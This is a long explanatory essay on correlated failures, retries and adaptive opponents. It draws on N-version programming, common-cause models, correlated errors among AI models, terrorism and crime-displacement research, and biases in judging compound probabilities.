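The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independent calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that small differences in the conditions under which people write programs would do little to reduce shared failures.

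The usual explanation comes from Eckhardt and Lee, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) summarise it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. People who have never met still make similar mistakes, because some parts of a problem are harder or less clear than others. Mathematically, each input has a difficulty, which is the chance that a randomly chosen version will fail on it. The chance that two versions both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Suppose half of all versions fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs and none fail on the rest. A version then fails 0.5% of the time on average, so independence would imply that two fail together 0.0025% of the time. The true figure is 0.25%, a hundred times higher.

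The variance is the same term that made retries less useful when tasks differed in difficulty. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions produced by different methods. The benefit of using two methods depends on whether the inputs that are hard for one are also hard for the other. If they aren't, the two can do as well as versions that fail independently, or better.

Independence between two alternatives is hard to prove when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming it for systems that must almost never fail. Showing that two versions of a program fail together less than once in a billion runs would take billions of runs.

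### A simple model of common causes

Machines have the same problem. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration damaged all three parts of a triply redundant system. To allow for a *common-cause failure* like this one, engineers often use the *beta-factor model*. It divides each component's chance of failure, q, into two parts. A share β comes from causes that disable every component at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component alone. For n components:

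P(all n fail) ≈ [(1 − β)q]^n + βq

Suppose a pump fails 1% of the time and β is 10%. Two pumps then both fail about 0.108% of the time, over ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. A third pump lowers the figure only to 0.100%, because the common cause alone accounts for 0.1%. Removing the common cause would therefore help far more than adding more pumps.

The model is crude, since a real shared cause may disable only two of three pumps, and someone has to estimate β. But it makes explicit how much of the failure probability is shared. Each of the ten ways of starting the factory fails 80% of the time, and 75 of those 80 percentage points come from the missing permit, so β is 94%.

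### AI models that make the same mistakes

Researchers can now repeat these experiments cheaply with AI. Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the same kind of entry test, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases. Two or more of the 48 programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

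That is an excess of 3.7 times, against about ten times for the students, but this doesn't show that the agents were more independent, because one program failed 10,469 times and accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Within each programming language, the excess was between 17 and 155 times. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

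Redundancy still helped, because voting removed mistakes that only one program made, though not those that several shared. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved only 43% or 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all of them. Asking for a more unusual solution made almost no difference.

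An agent with alternative routes needs only one to succeed, unlike a vote, which needs a majority to be right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulates a case where one success is enough. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of that gap is legitimate, because every firm should turn down an applicant who can't do the job. Even so, an applicant who treated the firms as independent would get a badly wrong estimate of the chance of an interview.

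Two tests of knowledge show how much the value of extra models can vary:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, and that at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A majority vote scored only 84.3%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.
- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine leading models 1,586 decisions based on cancer treatment guidelines. On 36% of them, none of the nine gave the correct answer. A further set of questions, based on published cases, defeated all nine even more often, but there the "correct" answer was whatever the doctor had done, often in an unusual case.

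In the legal test, at least one of the other 14 models correctly answered most of the questions the best model got wrong, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses because the questions were multiple choice. Benefiting from the other models would require a way to tell which answer was right. In the medical test, all nine models got more than a third of the guideline decisions wrong.

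Better models don't necessarily fail more independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges each err 8% of the time, at that correlation both err on 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. A second judge therefore removes less than half of the first one's errors, even if someone always picks the correct verdict when the two disagree.

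Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation ρ into an effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is 1.4 for these three. Adding more similar judges would never raise it above 1/0.56, or 1.8. The effective number describes how precisely the judges' average error rate can be estimated, so it shouldn't replace n in the formula for the chance of at least one success.

Kim and colleagues likewise found that more accurate models tended to agree with each other more when they were wrong, even after allowing for shared developers and designs. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. So whether alternatives become more or less independent as AI improves may depend on the task.

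Other measurements vary widely, partly because studies define "error" differently. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in estimating unfamiliar quantities correlated at 0.91 within one model and 0.59 between different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models. That figure probably overstates how similarly the models reason, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

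Choosing alternatives that differ from each other somewhat reduces how often they fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the structure of ordinary text written by 38 models, then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Pairs that wrote most differently still shared more wrong answers than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of pairs that wrote most alike.

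### Taking out what the routes share

The remedy for double counting is to deal with the shared conditions first and combine the routes afterwards. Write c for one possible state of those conditions, such as "the permit arrives" or "the week is busy". Then:

P(goal) = Σ over c of P(c) × P(at least one route succeeds | c)

A forecaster can multiply the routes' chances of failure within each state if no other important dependency links them. Suppose a courier has six routes. All six need the recipient to be at home, which has a 60% chance, and four also need the port to be open, which has a 50% chance. Each route has an independent 30% chance of success when the conditions it needs are met.

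If the recipient is at home and the port is open, all six routes are available, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%. If the port is closed, two routes remain, and the chance is 1 − 0.7^2, or 51%. The average is 70%, and multiplying it by the 60% chance that the recipient is at home gives 42%. Adding the six routes' overall chances would have given 72%, and treating the routes as independent would have given 54%.

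The recipient is a bottleneck because every route depends on it, but two routes avoid the port. A forecaster who treated the port as a requirement for every route would get 0.6 × 0.5 × 88%, or 26%, and would ignore those two routes.

After separating out a shared condition, the forecaster has to re-estimate each route's chance assuming that the condition holds. Each of the factory's ten routes had a 20% chance overall but an 80% chance with the permit. Multiplying the permit's 25% chance by the original 20% would count the permit obstacle twice and give each route a 5% chance, which is too low.

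To check whether the routes still share a cause of failure, the forecaster can imagine that one has failed for an unknown reason, even though all the listed conditions were favourable. If this would lower the estimate for the others, the routes still have something in common, perhaps a skill the agent lacks or a false belief about how the world works. The forecaster may not think to list such a cause, just as Knight and Leveson's students would not have listed confusing angles with their cosines as a risk to their programs.

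A forecaster can still reserve some probability for causes of failure that nobody can name, as engineers do with β. If ten independent routes each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. If there is a 10% chance that some unknown fault would defeat all ten, the chance that at least one succeeds can't be higher than 90%, and adding an eleventh route wouldn't raise that limit.

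## Opponents who respond to failed attempts

Unlike a storm that stops the ferry, a guard or a police force has an interest in where the courier goes next, and may use each failed attempt to make the next one harder or prevent it.

Suppose a prisoner has a 10% chance of escaping on each attempt. After a failure, there is a chance d that the guards move the prisoner to a cell from which nobody can escape. Otherwise they notice nothing, and the prisoner can try again under the same conditions, as often as necessary. Write p for the chance of success on each attempt and P for the chance of ever escaping. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails and leaves the prisoner in the original position, where the chance of escaping is still P. So:

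P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

Solving for P gives:

P = p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]

| Chance that a failure is final (d) | Chance of ever escaping | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10 |
| 1% | 92% | 9.2 |
| 10% | 53% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 10% | 1 |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. A single attempt has odds of 1 to 9, and dividing those odds by d gives the odds of ever escaping, which are 10 to 9 when d is 10% and 2 to 9 when d is 50%. Retries can multiply the chance of success by at most 1/d, no matter how many the agent attempts, so they can at most double it if half of all failures are final.

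Forecasters seldom know d, and putting its average into the formula underestimates the chance of success. Suppose the guards are equally likely to be careless (d = 0%) or alert (d = 50%). The prisoner's chance of success is the average of 100% and 18%, or 59%. Putting the average d of 25% into the formula gives only 31%.

### Opponents who learn

Guards may also repair whatever weakness an attempt has revealed. Suppose no failure is final, but the prisoner's chance of success starts at 10% and halves with each attempt, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, which never falls below 81%. Even with endless attempts, the prisoner therefore has only about a 19% chance of escape, and more than half of that comes from the first attempt. If each failure also has a 10% chance of being final, the total falls only to 17%, because the later attempts add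 little to it.

An agent that can retry forever is certain to succeed only if its chances don't shrink too quickly. It will eventually succeed if the chances of success on each attempt, given that all earlier attempts failed, add up to infinity. If they add up to a finite number and no single attempt is certain to work, the agent may never succeed. In the halving example, they add up to 20%. The same rule explains why the courier who kept calling on recipients who might have moved away could never get above 50%.

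Even when success is certain given unlimited attempts, it can take too many to be practical. Suppose the prisoner's chance of escape is 10% on the first attempt, 5% on the second, 3.3% on the third and so on, always 10% divided by the attempt number. These chances add up to infinity, so the prisoner is certain to escape eventually, but needs more than 500 attempts for an even chance and about five billion for a 90% chance. An opponent who can't push the chance below some fixed level is much less of an obstacle. If that level is 1% and no failure rules out another attempt, 230 further attempts give at least a 90% chance of escape.

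The agent may also learn from a failed attempt. The prisoner can find out which corridor the guards watch, and if that raises the next attempt's chance of success by as much as the guards' repairs lower it, the simple retry formula is about right again. A forecaster therefore has to compare how much each side learns from a failure and how quickly it can act on what it learns.

### Acting now or waiting

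If a failure may be final, an agent has a reason to pass up a weak opportunity. Suppose the prisoner has a 10% chance of escaping now, and building work will raise it to 40% next year. A prisoner who tries now and fails can try again next year unless the guards intervene, which happens with probability d. If d is 50%, trying now gives a total chance of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 28%, so it is better to wait for the 40% chance. If d is zero, trying now gives a total of 46%, so the early attempt is worth making.

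In general, write V for the chance of success if the agent waits. An early attempt is worthwhile if p + (1 − p)(1 − d)V is greater than V, which rearranges to:

V < p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]

The right-hand side is the same as the final-failure formula, so the percentages in the table are also break-even points. If half of failures are final, a prisoner with a 10% chance of success today should wait for any later opportunity with a chance above 18%. If only a tenth of failures are final, the later chance must be above 53% to justify waiting. If failing doesn't reduce the chance of succeeding later, waiting is never better than trying now and trying again later if that fails.

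V has to include the risks of waiting. If there is a 60% chance that the prisoner will be transferred to another prison before the building work starts, waiting gives only a 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, chance of success, and the prisoner should try now. An early failure that isn't final can still do harm. If it made the guards more watchful and halved next year's chance, it would affect the decision as much as raising d from 50% to 75%.

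*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who acts only when the chance of success reaches a chosen threshold. More patient attackers set a higher threshold, so they wait longer and succeed more often. Suppose the chance of success each month is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. An attacker who insists on at least 50% waits two months on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One who insists on at least 90% waits ten months on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The defences are the same, so a success rate measured on impatient attackers would be too low for patient ones. A long period without attempts is also weak evidence that an agent is incapable, since a patient agent may be waiting for a better chance.

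An agent may be able to find out which route works before committing to one. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who can carry out only one of two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with 60%. Without more information, the attacker does best to choose B, for a 60% chance. If research can reveal whether B will work, the attacker can switch to A when B would fail. Assuming the plans' outcomes are independent, this raises the chance of success to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%. Trying B and then A would give the same chance, but the defender would see B fail before the attacker tried A.

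### Risk models with fixed probabilities

Brown and Cox criticised a standard way of estimating the risk of terrorism, which multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and the damage it would do. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security used a more elaborate calculation of this kind to compare 28 biological agents that terrorists might use. Experts gave a probability to each branch of a tree of events, including the branches for the terrorists' own decisions.

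In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, rejected this treatment of decisions. It argued that the analysis should use an intelligent adversary's aims and view of the defences to calculate the probability that the adversary chooses a given course of action. The committee also wanted the department to stop modelling several attacks in succession, partly because it believed that every assumption and number in the model would change after the first attack. It also found mathematical errors and advised against using the model for decisions until the department had corrected it.

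Brown and Cox's example shows how a fixed probability can lead to the wrong defence. Suppose a successful attack on either of two targets, A or B, would kill a million people. Protecting one target would save 900,000 of them if the attacker chose that target, while splitting the protection would save 800,000 whichever target the attacker chose. If the attacker picks B without researching it, protecting B alone saves an expected 540,000 lives and splitting saves 480,000. If the attacker researches B first and switches to A when B won't work, protecting B alone still saves 540,000, but splitting saves 576,000.

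Past success rates can mislead for another reason. In a second invented example, 46% of attacks of type A have succeeded and only 11% of type B, so A looks like the one to defend against. But skilled attackers have made nearly all their attacks by A, and unskilled ones most of theirs by B. Skilled attackers succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and unskilled ones 5% and 10%. If better defences against A push everyone to B, the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%. (The 91% comes from only 11 attacks, but Brown and Cox need only show that such a reversal is possible.)

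Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, had already defended the use of expert probabilities against the committee. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the forecaster knows, so experts can base their estimates on current defences and intelligence and reassess them when the defences change. They also pointed out that it is almost impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so a model that assumes terrorists respond in the best possible way may also be wrong. They wanted analysts to use several methods side by side, including game theory.

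Ezell later objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They recommended choosing defences that do reasonably well whatever an attacker might know.

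Ezell and colleagues are right that ordinary probability can handle an adaptive attacker. The 72% in the example is a probability based only on what the defender knows. But the defender gets that figure by working out what the attacker would do after each possible discovery. An expert who simply judged plan B to have a 60% chance would have missed it. Reassessing the figures after building a defence is too late for a defender who has to choose between two defences now. That defender has to predict how attackers would respond to each one, and the size of the response depends on how readily attackers switch in practice.

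### Metal detectors and hijackings

Airports in the United States and elsewhere began to install metal detectors in January 1973. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined how terrorists' attacks changed afterwards, using quarterly counts of international attacks from 1968 to 1988. Its statistical model predicted the number of each type of attack from recent numbers of all the types and included variables for the introduction of six policies, so it could show whether a policy that reduced one type of attack was followed by more of another.

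Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations increased. Fortifying US embassies led in the long run to fewer sieges and more assassinations. Enders explained in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups have scarce resources and, like businesses, switch to a similar activity when the cost of one goes up.

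*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) notes that hijackings and other hostage-taking are good substitutes because both can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and wide publicity. The switch to kidnappings also made some attacks worse, since kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, after attackers had found ways around the detectors.

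CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports* reports the results of Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), who combined five studies of airport security. After security was tightened, there were on average about 6.3 fewer hijackings per period but 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, enough to fully offset the drop in hijackings. The change in the total number of attacks was not statistically significant.

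That is the best evidence for nearly complete substitution, but it is weaker than it looks. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are closer to one test than to five. Other attacks might have increased after 1973 for reasons unrelated to airports. A total with no significant change could also have risen or fallen somewhat.

Many hijackers wanted to reach Cuba, so a kidnapping on the ground was no good substitute. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, by Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), found that fewer hijackers tried to divert planes to Cuba once Cuba had made hijacking a crime. It also found that hijackings became more frequent after a cluster of earlier ones, but only if those had succeeded. So would-be hijackers seem to have learned from other people's attempts as well as their own.

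### Later studies of terrorism

Studies of other defences have found much less substitution. Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable*, tested whether three measures that made particular attacks harder had led terrorists to change their weapons, targets or types of attack, and found that in most cases they had not. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, examined the security measures that the United States introduced after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If terrorists had moved their attacks abroad, attacks on American targets there should have increased as attacks at home became harder, but the data did not support this.

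In *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), Hsu and colleagues found that the share of attacks abroad causing at least one death rose from 23% before October 2001 to about 64% afterwards. Much of the increase came from Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States was at war. Without those two countries, the rise was 18 percentage points. This smaller rise could reflect some switching to deadlier kinds of attack, which a count of attacks would not show.

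Perry, Apel and colleagues (2016) studied the barrier that Israel began building in the West Bank in 2002. Because Israel built it in sections, they could compare attacks near finished and unfinished parts between 1999 and 2011. They concluded that the barrier and the security operations around it had reduced suicide bombings and other attacks, with little if any displacement. The study can't separate the barrier's effect from that of the operations, which may have stopped some attackers whatever route they chose.

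Attackers do sometimes switch targets. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, cites an al-Qaeda cell in Turkey that gave up a plan to attack the well-defended US embassy in 2003 and attacked a British consulate instead. Such cases don't show how often groups switch, because plans that never lead to an attack are much harder to observe.

### Displacement of ordinary crime

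Criminologists have far more data on the same question, which they call *displacement*. If a street gets better locks or lighting, burglars may move to the next street, wait, or turn to another crime. But crime can also fall in places that nobody has protected (a *diffusion of benefits*), perhaps because offenders don't know where the new measures end.

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of measures that make crimes harder or riskier to commit in particular places. Of the more than 200 evaluations they began with, 102 allowed some check for displacement or diffusion, giving 574 checks in total. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall comparison, any displacement tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime.

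The 26% is the share of checks that found some sign of crime moving elsewhere. It doesn't measure how much of the prevented crime moved. *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, so the percentages are only a general guide. Evaluators also tend to look at nearby streets and similar crimes, so they may miss an offender who has gone further away or switched to a different kind of crime.

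Reviews of policing and other measures broadly agree that crime displacement is limited. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* reports that displacement is rarely total. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers 43 studies of larger areas, where crime that moved to the next street would still be counted in the same area, and also finds displacement uncommon. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* identifies 28 studies in which crime moved to another place, half of them involving surveillance such as police patrols, but concludes that diffusion of benefits is more likely than displacement.

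CREST's review also reports that offenders typically put off their crimes when they believed that extra foot patrols were temporary. In the earlier inequality, a patrol that will leave next month makes V high, so waiting is better than risking arrest today.

### When opponents can close one route but not the rest

The chance r of succeeding after a route has closed is the chance that the agent tries another route multiplied by the chance that the new attempt works. If 90% of blocked attackers switch but only a third of them then succeed, r is 30%. Most of the studies above count attacks or crimes, so they are better evidence about switching than about success. Even if attackers replaced every blocked attack with another, their chance of getting what they want could still fall a lot.

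Motives probably explain much of the difference between the hijackings and ordinary crime. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced* (European Crime Prevention Network, 2022) notes that displacement requires offenders who are able to change their place, time or method, and determined enough to do it. A burglar whose usual neighbourhood gets better locks would have to find transport and learn a new area, and may decide it isn't worth the trouble. An organisation that takes hostages to free its prisoners still wants those prisoners freed after airports become secure.

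Substitution should be nearly complete when the agent wants a result that several methods would achieve equally well, already has the skills and money for another method, and faces a defence that covers only one of them. Substitution is also easier when the agent can see the defence in advance. An attacker who notices a metal detector can change plans without risking arrest, but one who discovers a hidden defence by failing may not get another attempt.

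Substitution is partial when the blocked route had a special advantage, as an aircraft did for someone who wanted to reach Cuba, or when changing routes takes more time and effort than the agent is willing to spend. It is also partial when the defence acts on the agent rather than the route. A burglar who finds one door locked can still try the windows, unless he is arrested. In the formula, better locks lower p for one route, while a higher chance of arrest raises d for all of them.

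Measures against the agent can backfire, though. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe how attacks on American and British interests jumped in the three months after the United States bombed Libya in 1986, partly from British bases, and took about a year to return to their earlier level. The raid was meant to reduce the attackers' means, but it seems to have increased their motivation. A forecaster who raises d because an opponent is likely to retaliate should therefore ask whether the retaliation would stop the agent or only provoke further attempts.

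## How people misjudge chains and alternatives

Forecasters who judge a plan by feel, without doing the arithmetic, tend to make predictable errors. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets on a single event and bets on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three of the bets, in which a player draws marbles from a bag and puts each one back before the next draw:

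| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red on all seven draws, from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Red on a single draw, from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Red at least once in seven draws, from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the first bet to the second and the second to the third, although the first was the least likely to win and the third the most likely.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to *anchoring*, which means starting from a number already in view and adjusting it too little. People don't go far enough down from 90% in the first bet or up from 10% in the third. Anchoring should therefore make people overrate long plans and underrate repeated chances. A plan with ten independent steps, each 90% likely to succeed, has only a 35% chance of success, while ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of at least one success.

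### Later tests with spinners, marbles and buttons

*Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) found both errors in the same people. Participants saw sets of three spinners, each partly black, and estimated the chance that all three arrows would land on black. The true chances ranged from 0.2% to 12.5%. All three arrows can't be more likely to land on black than the least likely one is alone, yet only 22% of participants kept to this limit in all 12 sets. Even those who nearly always kept to it gave an average estimate of at least 1% for the sets with a true chance of 0.2%.

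Fischhoff also asked participants for the chance that at least one of the 12 sets would come up all black. The correct answer was 46%. On average, participants gave lower figures than their own estimates for the separate sets implied, even though they also overestimated how many sets would succeed.

How often people judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone varies greatly with the events. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) reports that 80% or more of judgements contain this error for some pairs of events, while for other pairs it is very rare.

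The direction of the error can also change. In *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, Yousif and Keil (2020) first repeated the marble experiment with new numbers. Drawing 20 times from a jar where one marble in 20 is red gives a 64% chance of getting red at least once, but 74 of 100 people preferred a single draw with a 60% chance. Other participants, asked to estimate the chance for the 20 draws, put it at 42% on average.

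Yousif and Keil then asked people about pressing a button 100 times when it gives a prize one time in 100. This time people overestimated the chance of at least one prize, which is 63%. The larger number of attempts doesn't explain the reversal, because people who imagined 100 draws from a jar with one red marble in 100 estimated only 38% on average. Yousif and Keil suggest that people imagine a causal connection between the presses. For example, if each press used up one of 100 possible outcomes, a prize would be certain by the hundredth press.

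Anchoring on the single-event chance would pull the estimate down towards 1%, so it can't explain the button result. A forecaster therefore can't correct intuitive estimates about repeated attempts just by always raising them.

### What people miss when a list is incomplete

In the experiments with marbles, spinners and buttons, people knew or could see the chance of each event and only had to combine those chances. A real forecaster also has to decide which events to consider. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 that used a *fault tree*, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong.

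College students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, and estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch would cause. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. If these groups had allowed for the missing causes, their figure for "other" should have equalled the full-tree group's total for "other" and the three missing branches. Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

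| Group | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" expected in the shortened tree | "Other" actually given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first shortened tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, second shortened tree | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, first shortened tree | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students were. That seems a little harsh, because on the same shortened tree the mechanics made about 41% of the necessary adjustment and the students made 16%, although only 29 mechanics took part. The expected figures come from other people's judgements, not from records of breakdowns. So the experiment shows that a list changes people's estimates, but not that the longer list makes them more accurate.

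Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) examines three possible reasons why people give too little probability to branches missing from a fault tree. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the tree to include everything important.

For a plan, the counterpart of "all other problems" is r, the chance of still reaching the goal after something on the list has gone wrong. If people neglect unlisted routes as they neglect unlisted faults, they will set r too low. But they may also neglect unlisted obstacles, which would make the plan look safer than it is. In a second study by Slovic and colleagues, people who saw a shortened tree gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. So an incomplete list makes a forecaster too hopeful if it leaves out more obstacles than ways around them, and too pessimistic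 if it leaves out more ways around them than obstacles.

### How spelling out the cases changes the total

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of such effects. They propose that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. Write s(A) for the support for A and s(B) for the support for its alternative, B. Then:

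judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

People generally judge an event to be more likely when its description lists the cases it covers. For example, they give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

Suppose "the parcel arrives" has a support of 2 and "the parcel doesn't arrive" has a support of 3, so a forecaster judges the chance of delivery to be 40%. Describing success as arrival "by ferry, by road or in some other way" might raise its support to 3 and the judged chance to 50%. Describing failure instead as "a customs seizure, a storm, a breakdown or some other problem" might raise its support to 4.5 and lower the judged chance of delivery to 31%, although the courier's real chance is the same in all three cases.

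People's estimates for separate cases can add up to too much even when there is no detailed list to take as a hint that the listed cases matter. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could reasonably take that digit as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

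Support theory is compatible with Bar-Hillel's finding that people underrate "at least one", because the errors arise at different steps. Bar-Hillel's participants knew the chance of each draw but combined the chances badly, while Tversky and Koehler's gave too much probability to each case they were asked about. A forecaster who writes out the probabilities and uses the right formula avoids the first error but can still make the second. If so, listing obstacles in detail will make the estimate too low, and listing routes in detail will make it too high.

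### The multiple-stage fallacy in reverse

One forum writer calls the second mistake a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy", where slight overestimates of the probabilities of many alternatives add up to a total that is much too high. The original multiple-stage fallacy is to slightly underestimate the probability of each of many necessary stages, which makes their product much too low.

Underestimating each stage of a plan and overestimating each alternative route can cause errors of the same size. Suppose a plan has 20 independent stages, each 95% likely to succeed, and a forecaster puts each at 90%. The plan has a 36% chance of success, but the forecaster's figures imply 12%. Now suppose an agent has 20 independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, and the forecaster puts each at 10%. The chance that every route fails is also 36%, and the forecaster's figures again imply 12%. The estimated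 chance of success is therefore 88%, when it should be 64%.

The writer observed that people rarely do the second calculation explicitly. They more often call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many possibilities would be enough, and leave the total vague. That makes the error harder to check. With explicit figures, adding the probabilities of the alternatives can expose the error by giving a total above 100%, whereas a product of probabilities never looks impossible, however low it is.

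Commenters on the post brought up De Morgan's laws, rules of logic under which "neither A nor B happens" means the same as "A doesn't happen and B doesn't happen". An argument from many alternatives is therefore also an argument about a chain of failures, and the same mistakes can affect both. One commenter questioned the symmetry, because people usually multiply the probabilities in a chain as if the stages were independent, but add the probabilities of alternatives as if no two could happen together.

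Multiplying the chance that A doesn't happen by the chance that B doesn't happen gives the chance that neither happens if A and B are independent, but not if they exclude each other. Suppose each has a 30% chance and they can't both happen. The chance that neither happens is 100% − 30% − 30% = 40%, but multiplying gives 70% × 70% = 49%.

The solution, given in another reply, is to make each probability conditional on what came before. A fails in 70 of 100 cases, and B then fails in 40 of those 70, or about 57%. Multiplying 70% by 57% gives the correct 40% chance that both fail. De Morgan's laws hold whether or not the events are independent, and the chain rule gives the right probabilities. But this mathematical symmetry doesn't show that people make the two mistakes equally often, and nobody in the discussion offered evidence on that.

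Another suggestion was to avoid both kinds of argument and give only a few strong reasons. This would prevent some inflated totals, but it would also leave out real chances of success. If an agent has 20 independent routes, each with a 5% chance of working, its overall chance of success is 64%. A forecaster who considered only three of those routes would estimate 14%.

### Do AI forecasters do better?

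Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 AI models for the chance that a stock's return would fall within various ranges. They treated each answer as the price of a bet and calculated the largest profit that someone betting against the model could guarantee. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*, and one exists only if the model's probabilities contradict each other.

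In one of the worst cases, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall and 38.33% to a small rise, but 81.67% to "a small fall or a small rise". The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. Support theory predicts that people will err in the other direction, giving the combined event less than the sum of its parts, though one example can't establish a pattern.

As a share of the amount staked, the guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B more closely and found that its answers became less coherent when they added "and" questions, such as whether two stocks would both rise. Sets of the same size were also less coherent when their questions were more closely connected, so having more answers to compare doesn't fully explain the drop.

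Irrelevant remarks also made the model less coherent. One of the largest effects came from a note in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but mentioned a gut feeling of "around 70%". This resembles anchoring in people, but the experiment measured contradictions between answers, not how far each answer moved towards 70%.

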